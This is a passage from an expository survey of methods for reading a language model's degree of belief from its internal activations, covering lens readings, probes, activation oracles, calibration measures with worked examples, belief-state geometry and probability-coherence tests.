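The results for correct and incorrect examples diverged abruptly, between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the later decline to attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Some of these heads copied the wrong labels from the examples. Removing five of them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones.

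This is good evidence that the last layers can override a better answer, though stopping early helped other models less. The improvement was 2.7 percentage points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX, and the second figure is within the margin of error. The wrong answers also may not have been mistakes, since a prompt full of swapped labels can reasonably be read as a request to swap them again. Halawi and colleagues also adjusted the raw probabilities. In two-class tasks, they compared each label's probability with its median across the dataset to correct for a general preference for one label. Their results therefore show that the middle layers rank cases better, but not that a probability of 0.7 at layer 16 means roughly 70% confidence.

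Belrose and colleagues extended these findings to more models with the tuned lens, so the lens can detect some disagreements between layers even though it is trained to match the model's output. This makes sense if the wrong answer appears only in late layers. The tuned lens applies one fixed correction per layer to the activation at one position, so it cannot predict labels that later attention heads will copy from elsewhere in the prompt. It is more likely to miss a disagreement when the activation already contains the answer that the model will give.

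### Trajectories across layers

One could track how the reading changes across layers instead of choosing one layer. The reading might settle earlier and fluctuate less for claims the model is confident about. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this idea in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using the tuned lens on 5 models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They rescaled the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to 1, much as in the true-or-false reading, and compared how these probabilities changed across layers for right and wrong answers.

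The probability of the eventual answer rose sharply at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, although it levelled off lower for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the model settled on its final choice. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later, and the correlation between being wrong and settling later was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset version. But it was below 0.3 in 58 of them, so the layer is weak evidence of whether any single answer is wrong.

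Kim and colleagues treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones, which is only roughly right. A model can be confident in a wrong answer or guess correctly when unsure, and such cases would blur any difference between the trajectories. The tuned lens may also have made the trajectories look more alike than they are, because it learns to predict the model's final choice in both cases.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, had more success by training a classifier on many lens features at once. The features included the entropy of each layer's distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and the rank of the token that the model eventually chose. Across six models, the classifier with logit lens features was 73% to 78% accurate at predicting whether answers to trivia questions were correct. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 57% to 74%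 accurate. The improvement ranged from 4 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B to 19 for LLaMA-2-13B. Tuned lens features did about as well on the three models where they were tried. Lens outputs evidently carry some information about correctness, but the classifier needed labelled answers to extract it, as an ordinary probe would.

Another risk of training a classifier on trajectories is that they contain a lot of unrelated information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models images and questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then tried to recover other facts about the image from the logits of "Yes" and "No" alone.

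A linear probe given only the final pair of logits identified the object's colour 14% of the time, barely above the 12% expected by chance. When given the tuned lens values of the same two logits at every layer, it identified the colour between 62% and 68% of the time, and the object's shape at least 93% of the time, compared with 33% by chance for shape. These trajectories also contained information about background objects that the question had not mentioned. A classifier trained on trajectories of "True" and "False" could therefore use a statement's subject, or some other incidental feature, as a shortcut to the labels.

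### Tracking a change of mind

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (September 2026) used the logit lens to track changes during a long piece of reasoning. It aimed to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems according to whether its final answers are right. Generating alternative continuations from an intermediate point can show which steps matter, but this takes a lot of compute, so it helps to choose points where the likely outcome changes.

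The lens-based method waits until the model has finished a solution. It then goes back to the line breaks, adds "So the final answer is" at each, and inserts the answer that the model eventually gave. At every layer l, it adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens to get a value b(l). The size of the belief shift between two consecutive line breaks is the distance between their sets of values:

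shift = √( Σₗ [b_after(l) − b_before(l)]² )

Suppose a model has three layers with values of −6, −4 and −1 before a step, and −6, −1 and −1 after it. The shift is 3 even though the final layer has not changed, so the measure can detect a change that does not appear in the model's output.

The study estimated the model's chance of reaching the right answer from each point by generating 16 continuations and counting how many were correct, then compared several such signals with this estimate. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, the best signal was one of three belief-shift measures, only one of which used a lens. The margins were sometimes small. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the average error was between 5.94 and 5.99 for the two measures that needed no fitting, and 6.04 for GPT-5.5's ratings of each step's importance.

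In training, the lens method often beat simpler ways of choosing branching points, but so did asking the model for its answer at each point. On mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B scored 22.2% with the lens, 23.3% with direct asking, and 20.7% with the best other method. On programming problems, the lens method did worse than branching at the midpoint for two of the three models. The study supports using a lens to find where a model's commitment to an answer changes. It does not establish how confident the model is at any point, and the answer whose probability the lens tracks may be wrong.

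### Token probabilities and event probabilities

All these readings use the probability of a word such as "True" as a stand-in for the probability of a claim. In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper first posted in 2025, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that this confuses tasks with different ideal answers. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model has to complete the sentence "The coin landed on". The model could have at least two reasonable goals, and neither is to give "heads" a probability of 0.7.

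If the goal is to imitate text, the right probability depends on what people write, and they may mention heads more often than the coin lands heads. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

A model that always answers "heads" will be right 70% of the time, which is the best it can do. Answering "heads" with probability 0.7 and "tails" with probability 0.3 would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "heads" towards 1, even in a model that represents the coin's bias perfectly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which preserves some of the spread. The resulting probability mixes imitation and prediction, and has no obvious interpretation as a credence.

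Wagner and Abend's argument about output probabilities also threatens lens readings. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and has to answer "True or false?", "True" is the answer most likely to be correct. A final-layer reading of 0.98 could therefore reflect a sensible choice of answer by a model with considerable doubt. An earlier layer may represent the 0.7 before the model makes this choice. The urn test proposed by Levinstein and Herrmann could help to check this. A reading that matched the share of purple balls would look like a credence, while one near 1 would look like a decision about what to answer.

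Wagner and Abend recommend having the model report its probabilities explicitly. An answer such as "70%" is at least about the coin, and a model can say it with complete certainty. This makes the number's intended meaning clear, but the number can still be inaccurate, and many of the studies described earlier found stated confidence to be far too high.

### Readers that answer in words

An activation oracle replaces the lens with a second language model, which answers ordinary questions about the first model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples, some of which asked "Is this statement true?" about the activations from a statement. To show the oracle an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

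h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h.

An oracle's verdict on a statement may not reflect the other model's belief, because the oracle could reconstruct the statement from the activations and then judge it using its own knowledge. To test whether oracles do more than reconstruct text, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about fictional people and showed the oracles activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% for untrained ones. Oracles can therefore extract some information that is not in the text, but not reliably. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess without indicating any doubt.

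Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to attach a confidence to an oracle's answer. The task was to identify a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never write. Asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.53 across four oracles (0.5 is chance), and one oracle almost always answered 100. The best method was to score all 20 possible words and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, which gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. It also raised the oracles' accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%.

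For a question about truth, the same method would score only "True" and "False", as in the lens reading. But Torrielli and colleagues measured the oracle's confidence in its own answer, not the other model's credence. For example, an oracle could be 95% sure that a model's credence in the magnesium claim is about 0.5.

Natural language autoencoders don't require a question. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. This rewards descriptions that preserve a lot of information, which might include the uncertainty of the model under study about a claim. Researchers would still have to convert a phrase such as "unsure whether this is true" into a number.

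## Turning a probe score into a degree of belief

Probes and lenses produce numbers between 0 and 1, but a reading of 0.7 may mean only that a statement scored higher than one with a reading of 0.6. Researchers can calibrate the readings by adjusting them until, for example, about 70% of the statements with a reading of 0.7 are true. But even calibrated readings match the model's credences only under conditions that researchers usually cannot check.

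### Measuring and correcting calibration

Suppose a probe gives only two different readings on 100 statements with known labels (the numbers are invented):

| Reading | Statements | True statements | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 14 | 0.35 |

Both readings are too extreme. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the reading and the share of true statements, weighted by the number of statements:

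ECE = 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.3 − 0.35| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

Probe readings take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's average reading with the share of its statements that are true. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

Platt scaling can correct the readings. It takes the probe's raw score s, before the sigmoid, and fits two numbers A and B:

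p = σ(A·s + B)

Researchers choose the A and B that make the labels most probable on statements they held back when training the probe. In the example, the raw scores behind 0.9 and 0.3 are about 2.20 and −0.85. Setting A to 0.56 and B to −0.14 changes the readings to the required 0.75 and 0.35. A new statement with a raw score of 1 would get 0.60 instead of 0.73. Platt scaling keeps the statements in the same order as long as A is positive, so it improves calibration without changing AUROC.

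A low ECE is easy to achieve with a useless probe. Since 59 of the 100 statements are true, a probe that output 0.59 every time would have an ECE of 0. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the readings, exposes this. For the original readings it is:

(45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 14 × 0.7² + 26 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.218

| Readings | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.218 |
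| 0.75 and 0.35, after Platt scaling | 0 | 0.204 |
| 0.59 for every statement | 0 | 0.242 |

Lower is better for both measures. The uncalibrated probe has a better Brier score than the constant one because it separates mostly true statements from mostly false ones.

Calibration also depends on the mix of statements. If the researchers had left out 30 of the 45 true statements in the first group, half of the remaining 30 would be true, and Platt scaling would have lowered the group's reading from 0.75 to 0.5. The model and its activations would be the same. A model's credence in a statement cannot depend on which other statements are in the test set, so at most one of these calibrated readings could be its credence.

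### Accuracy is not credence

Suppose a model is certain of 100 statements, of which 70 are true, and its activations are similar for the true and false ones. A probe then scores best by outputting 0.7 for all 100, which gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21 but understates the model's confidence. A probe that correctly reported the model's certainty would output 1 every time and score worse on both measures, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.3.

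A calibrated probe can also overstate a model's credence. If the model has a credence of 0.6 in each of a group of statements, and 95% of them are true, a calibrated probe will output 0.95. Calibrated readings equal the model's credences only if those credences are calibrated too, and researchers often want to find out whether they are.

The 0.7 is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy magnesium tablets, because it allows for the model's mistakes. Someone checking whether the model believes what it has just told a user needs the credence of 1. So does someone checking whether the model is overconfident, because a calibrated probe would correct the overconfidence and so hide it.

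A probe trained on researchers' true/false labels may learn the researchers' view instead of the model's. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but nobody knows how a particular model classifies it.

An experiment on confidence training shows that a probe can learn something other than its target. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten small open models, each together with a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy was the probability the original model gave to the correct option. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

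consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. If a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others, H is about 0.17 and consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, accuracy is 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics left out of training. On medical questions, however, the output for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the output correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

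Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the models could learn how well they did on such questions. The medical test questions came from separate specialties. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on medicine or general science. When the probe read from the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

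These results are discouraging for detecting confident errors but more encouraging for measuring credence. On unfamiliar questions, the trained score mostly reflected how settled the model was on an answer, which is closer to belief than accuracy is. But consistency is different from credence, because a model can always choose the most likely answer while having considerable doubt about it, as Wagner and Abend's coin example showed. The fine-tuning also changed the models, so the probe did not read the original models' activations.

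### Claims the model knows nothing about

A probe with two classes scores every statement on a scale from false to true, even when the model has no information about it. For example, "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago" names a city and a country that do not exist. A probe trained only on real cities may output 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for this statement, because its training did not determine how to score invented places. Even an output of 0.5 could be mistaken for a well-founded credence.

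Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore add a third class. A statement counts as true for the model if the model's internal knowledge gives it a probability of at least ζ, a threshold above 0.5. It counts as false if its negation gets at least ζ, and as neither otherwise. Their probe, sAwMIL (sparse aware multiple-instance learning), outputs a score for each class. Scores of 0.5 for true, 0.5 for false and 0 for neither would indicate that the model is evenly divided between true and false. Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would indicate that it has no information about the claim. A two-class probe might give 0.5 for true and 0.5 for false in both cases.

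sAwMIL also avoids having to choose one token position in advance. Multiple-instance learning treats a statement as a bag of token activations with one label for the whole bag. Most tokens in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" say nothing about whether the sentence is true. The method first looks for the activations that most strongly support the label, then fits a linear boundary to those, with a separate direction for each class.

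The last step is conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. Suppose that, on labelled statements held back from training, the correct class scores at least 0.3 in 90% of cases. For a new statement, the set then includes every class that scores at least 0.3. If "true" scores 0.85, the set contains only "true", but if "true" scores 0.5 and "false" scores 0.4, it contains both. If the new statements resemble the held-back ones, the set will contain the correct class about 90% of the time. "Correct" here means matching the researchers' labels, so this guarantee does not establish the model's own credence in a statement.

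Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements, both affirmative and negated, were about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class, they generated realistic names, such as Staakess, by recombining short sequences of letters.

Two-class probes often confidently classified these invented statements as true or false, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. Asking the models directly also worked poorly because they tended to overuse one answer. A three-class support vector machine did well on the last token but worse when it used all the tokens. sAwMIL did about equally well in both settings and transferred best to new subjects.

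To test whether the models used these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut each statement off just before its final words, as in "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activation along the direction. They compared the effect on the correct ending with that on a random ending of the same length. The difference, in units of the leftover variation in the data, was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for the two-direction classifier of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for the mass-mean probe. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take as evidence that models do not represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one scale.

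The "neither" class is less clearly defined than the other two because it describes what the model presumably has not learned, whereas "true" and "false" describe the world. A probe could also learn to recognise unfamiliar names, which would not help with "Magnesium deficiency raises migraine risk", where every word is familiar and the training data probably contained conflicting evidence. And if ζ is 0.8, the definition counts both a well-founded credence of 0.6 and the absence of any credence as "neither". A three-class probe works well for flagging statements about things absent from the model's training data, but its intermediate values still need a separate test. A later section examines conditional credences computed from the probe's scores.

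### Tests in which the right credence is known

Researchers can test intermediate values in a setting where the evidence fixes the correct credence. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens and must infer the current state. The observer's belief state is a set of credences, one for each hidden state, and Bayes's rule gives their exact values.

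Their simplest example produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, named after what comes next: Zero, One and Random. An observer who knows the process but not its starting point should give each state a credence of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1:

| State before the token | Credence | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | State after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
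| Zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | One |
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Random |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each by this total gives the new credences: 2/3 that the process is now in Random, 1/3 that it is in Zero and 0 that it is in One. In matrix form, the update is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

η is the row of old credences, and each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting token x while moving from one given state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the products.

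If the second token is 0, the same calculation gives a credence of 1/2 in Zero, 1/2 in One and 0 in Random. The next token is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was before the observer had seen any tokens, even though the belief state has changed.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from such processes, without telling them about the hidden states. They then used linear regression to look for a map from an activation a to the correct credences b:

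b ≈ Wa + c

For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activations closely reproduced this fractal. The fit improved as training progressed, and a regression fitted to only 20% of the data also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

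A second process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the correct belief states well (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token probabilities poorly (0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all layers to recover the belief states, because the distinctions between them had partly disappeared by the last layer, which is used only to predict the next token.

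This is strong evidence that a transformer can encode graded credences, not just true or false. Because the regression used the correct credences as its labels, its output could in principle reflect an ideal observer's credences instead of the model's own. That risk is small here, because a network has to track something close to the ideal credences to predict the text well. The risk is greater for a model that reasons badly about magnesium, since its credences may be far from the ideal ones.

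Later work has looked for similar structure in more realistic settings. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) showed that the limits of the attention mechanism predict the shapes of the representations at intermediate layers. The exact Bayesian update may therefore be visible only at some depths.

Jerpelea (2026) used text much closer to ordinary English in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. While one language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions, ordered in a ring, and moved to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A second model, with 110 million parameters, learned only from this text. A linear map from the second model's activations partly recovered the correct credences about which direction was active (R² of 0.49).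 The direction with the highest reading was the active one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

A control model trained on text that jumped at random among all eight directions reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the fit came from identifying the current direction from the words, and only the remaining 0.08 came from predicting which direction was likely to come next.

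In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions roughly matched the distribution. When the average suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predicted average moved quickly. The predicted spread widened at first, as one might expect if the model had become less certain, and took about 300 tokens to return to the right value.

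The activations for different averages lay along a curve. A probe trained to tell an average of 300 from one of 350 worked less well on values further away, and pushing activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700 made the predictions too spread out at the midpoint. If credences in ordinary claims lie on a similar curve, one truth direction could sort claims correctly while equal steps along it corresponded to unequal changes in credence.

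Evidence from less artificial tasks is thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for groups of features arranged like belief states. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian assistant that learns a user's preferences about flights. Linear probes could recover the assistant's credences before and after new evidence, starting at roughly the 15th to 25th layer. The study notes that this does not show whether the models use those credences.

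Further training can make a model's decisions depend much less on a belief that can still be decoded. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained transformers on hidden Markov processes with two hidden variables, then rewarded them for decisions that depended on only one. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of the other variable that affects the next token was 98% as decodable as before, but the decisions were only 15% as sensitive to that variable. Models trained with reinforcement learning and a strong penalty for departing from the original model earned the same reward, and their sensitivity did not change.

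Li and colleagues likewise found that open language models don't always use the information that can be decoded from them. A probe on a chat model could therefore accurately measure a credence that the model formed in its original training but no longer acts on.

### The weight of evidence behind a credence

Two people can have the same credence and respond very differently to new evidence. Suppose someone starts out with no idea how biased a coin is, treating every bias as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

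p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They gave nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters the same information about a coin in different forms, such as a written-out sequence of tosses or a summary of the counts. They then added m new tosses and fitted this equation to the model's new estimates:

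new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

The weight is w = m·a/S. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, m is 16, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64, the number of old tosses.

The models were far from this ideal. Across the nine models, 64 observations counted as between 20 and 53 when presented as a sequence and between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary, depending on the model and the question. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In six models, the researchers also compared sequences and summaries that had led to almost identical estimates. After the same 16 new tosses, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the sequence in four models. In a fifth model, the estimate based on the sequence moved 2.5 times as far, and in the sixth the two moved about equally far.

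What the models appeared to believe about a coin also depended on how the researchers asked. After 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's probability for the next token followed the share of heads fairly closely (a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect), but its answer to how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses hardly followed it (a slope of 0.02). Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden degree of belief could predict the varied answers of capable models, but the smaller models in the coin study seem to have had, at most, a separate one for each way of asking. A probe's score might therefore match one of these answers and differ from the other.

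Li and colleagues think that the models store an estimate without a count of the evidence, and reread the text each time to determine how much new evidence should change that estimate. Two results support this. When three models wrote out the counts before answering, 64 observations were worth between 58 and 67 in either form. And when the researchers changed the estimate by adding a vector to the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the added estimate lasted about as well as one formed from the text.

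A credence reading does not show the weight of evidence behind it. A reading of 0.6 for "Many migraine patients are deficient in magnesium" could rest on one remembered blog post or on dozens of surveys. If that weight exists only in text the model can reread, a probe at a single position may not recover it. The coin experiments did not test claims learned in training, which have no such text in the prompt.

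### The strength of clinical evidence

Medical experts already grade how well studies support a claim. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 open models represent these grades, using 20,611 short clinical claims with four levels from high to very low. A linear probe on the last token separated the grades with a median AUROC of 0.718, compared with about 0.45 when the labels were shuffled. When asked for a grade, the models that gave usable answers were right 22.2% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. The probe was right 47.1% of the time on the same claims.

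That gap is less impressive than it looks, partly because nearly half of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time. Also, about 96% of the claims came from a database of trials, which Tayebi Arasteh graded by how each trial's risk of bias compared with that of the others in the collection. A model asked for a grade had no access to this scale, but the probe learned it from more than 14,000 labelled examples. The probe still did better on rank correlation, which does not depend on getting the exact level right. Its scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the grades, compared with −0.03 for the model's stated grades.

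The probe seems to have relied mainly on vocabulary. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim did better than the probe on every model, with an AUROC of 0.789, and adding the activations to it did not help. A probe trained on two of the grading systems performed at chance (0.52) on the third. The models' activations may therefore contain little information about evidence strength beyond what is in the wording.

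The direction for strength of evidence was at least distinct from the direction for truth. On claims chosen so that evidence grade and truth were unrelated, the two directions were perpendicular, and the grade direction predicted truth no better than chance. This makes sense, since trials have overturned many practices that once seemed well supported.

Tayebi Arasteh also trained a probe to flag claims with weak evidence, meaning those graded low or very low. Its median AUROC was 0.692, so it ranked claims better than chance and could help reviewers decide which to check first. But its raw outputs were worse as probabilities than a single fixed number. The probe's Brier score was between 0.2 and 0.3 (lower is better). About 73% of the test claims had weak evidence, and giving every claim a probability of 0.73 would have produced a score of 0.198.

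## Whether the readings obey the rules of probability

Coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief representation, concerns whether the readings are consistent with one another. Researchers can therefore test it without truth labels, unlike calibration, which compares readings with facts.

### The constraints

Let cr(A) be the credence in A, with cr(A) = p and cr(B) = q. The rules that matter most for judging arguments are:

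- Negation: cr(A) + cr(not A) = 1
- Conjunction: max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ cr(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)
- Conditional credence: cr(A | B) = cr(A and B) / cr(B), if cr(B) is above 0

The conjunction bounds come from listing the four possible cases. If x is the credence in "A and B", subtraction gives the rest:

| Case | Credence |
|---|---|
| Both A and B are true | x |
| Only A is true | p − x |
| Only B is true | q − x |
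| Neither is true | 1 − p − q + x |

None of these can be negative, so x can't be greater than p or q, and it can't be less than 0 or p + q − 1.

In the migraine argument, suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that magnesium deficiency raises migraine risk and 0.6 that many patients are deficient. Its credence that both are true must then be between 0.4 and 0.6, and would be 0.48 if the two claims were independent. A reading of 0.7 is incoherent because it implies a probability of −0.1 that only the second claim is true.

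The same numbers limit the conditional credence. The credence in the second claim given the first must be between 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A conditional reading of 0.9 would imply a credence of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the conjunction, which is again too high.

The traditional argument for obeying these rules treats a credence as a fair price for a bet. An agent with the incoherent credences above would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if both claims are true, and would accept $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the second claim is true. If both claims are true, the payouts cancel and the agent loses $0.10. Otherwise, the ticket it bought is worthless, so it loses at least $0.10.

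Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. As with the consistency rule in CCS, a probe could pass by outputting 0.5 for every statement. Readings near 0 or 1 also pass easily, since 1 × 1 = 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that one model's stated confidence was nearly always extreme, and attributed the model's good scores on conjunctions to this.

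### How readings change after a premise

An agent that learns only B should change its credence in A to its conditional credence, cr(A | B). If B supports A, the credence should rise, and if B is irrelevant, it should stay the same. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probe readings behave this way in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

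Schouten and colleagues used two kinds of text. One gave a school science question, some relevant facts and a proposed answer. For example, the facts might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in the northern winter, and the proposed answer might be that New York's shortest period of daylight is in June. The other kind described a picture that the model could not see. A description such as "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet". They labelled each premise, meaning a fact or a description, as correct or incorrect. In other versions, they removed the premises, swapped in unrelated ones or replaced their letters with random letters.

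These are the average readings for Llama-2-7B from logistic regression probes trained on texts with premises, at the most accurate layer for each kind of text:

| Premise | Science, premise supports hypothesis | Science, premise contradicts it | Picture, premise supports hypothesis | Picture, premise contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Called correct | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
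| Called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The readings moved strongly in the right direction when the premise was described as correct in the text. Even the readings from probes trained without any premises moved, though less strongly.

The last row is harder to interpret. If the model relies on the text, a supporting premise that the text calls incorrect should not raise the reading. But the model could instead ignore that label and rely on its own credence in the premise. The science premises are true, and the model may well have learned them in training, so a reading of 0.60 could reflect a mix of the two. This explanation does not apply to the pictures, because the model has no information about them except the text. When the text says that "Four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description, the reading for "The children are wet" should not rise from about 0.5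 to about 0.8. The description could be wrong in only one detail, but that possibility hardly justifies such a large increase.

Irrelevant text also caused errors. In science probes trained without premises, random letters moved the reading about as far as the real premise did (1.04 times as far for logistic regression), and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratios include movement in either direction, so irrelevant text may not have pushed readings consistently up or down. The 13-billion-parameter model did not make consistently smaller errors than the 7-billion-parameter one.

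Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe did better than chance on the hypothesis but ignored the premises, and they do not seem to have found one. A reading for a claim in the middle of an argument is therefore probably conditional on what came before it. Measuring the model's credence in the claim alone would require presenting it without the preceding text.

The last experiment tested whether the model uses the truth direction when it draws conclusions from a premise. In Llama-2-13B, the experiment pushed the activations at the end of each premise towards falsity and measured the reading for the hypothesis along the same direction. Readings for supported hypotheses fell by at most about ten percentage points, and those for contradicted hypotheses rose. This is good evidence that the model does use the direction. But in the same model, adding the premise had raised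 the readings of the most accurate probes by 20 to 40 points, so much of the premise's influence may reach the hypothesis in some other way. The size of the push was fixed in advance, and a larger one might have had more effect.

Context can also change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations for true and false answers, with and without a relevant passage. In four models, the two difference vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle layers, but never identical. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it. Context also generally increased the distance between the activations for true and false answers. A linear probe's raw score grows with this distance, so context could make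 the probe's readings more extreme even if the model had not become more confident.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) trained linear probes on models of 20 to 70 billion parameters as they played games, to predict facts hidden from the models, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five facts tested, but their readings drifted away from correct Bayesian updating as the rounds went on and depended too heavily on the first and most recent observations. As with other probes trained on true facts, these readings may differ from what the models believed.

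### Conditional credence and belief stability

One could also try to read a conditional credence directly. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad did this by giving models sentences of the form "Given x, P". They used the three-class probe sAwMIL, which scores a statement as true, false or neither, and trained a second version of it on conditional sentences. Each training sentence got its label from a fixed rule:

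- If x is true or neither, "Given x, P" has the same label as P.
- If x is false, "Given x, P" is neither.

The calibrated "true" score for "Given x, P" is their estimate of the credence in P given x.

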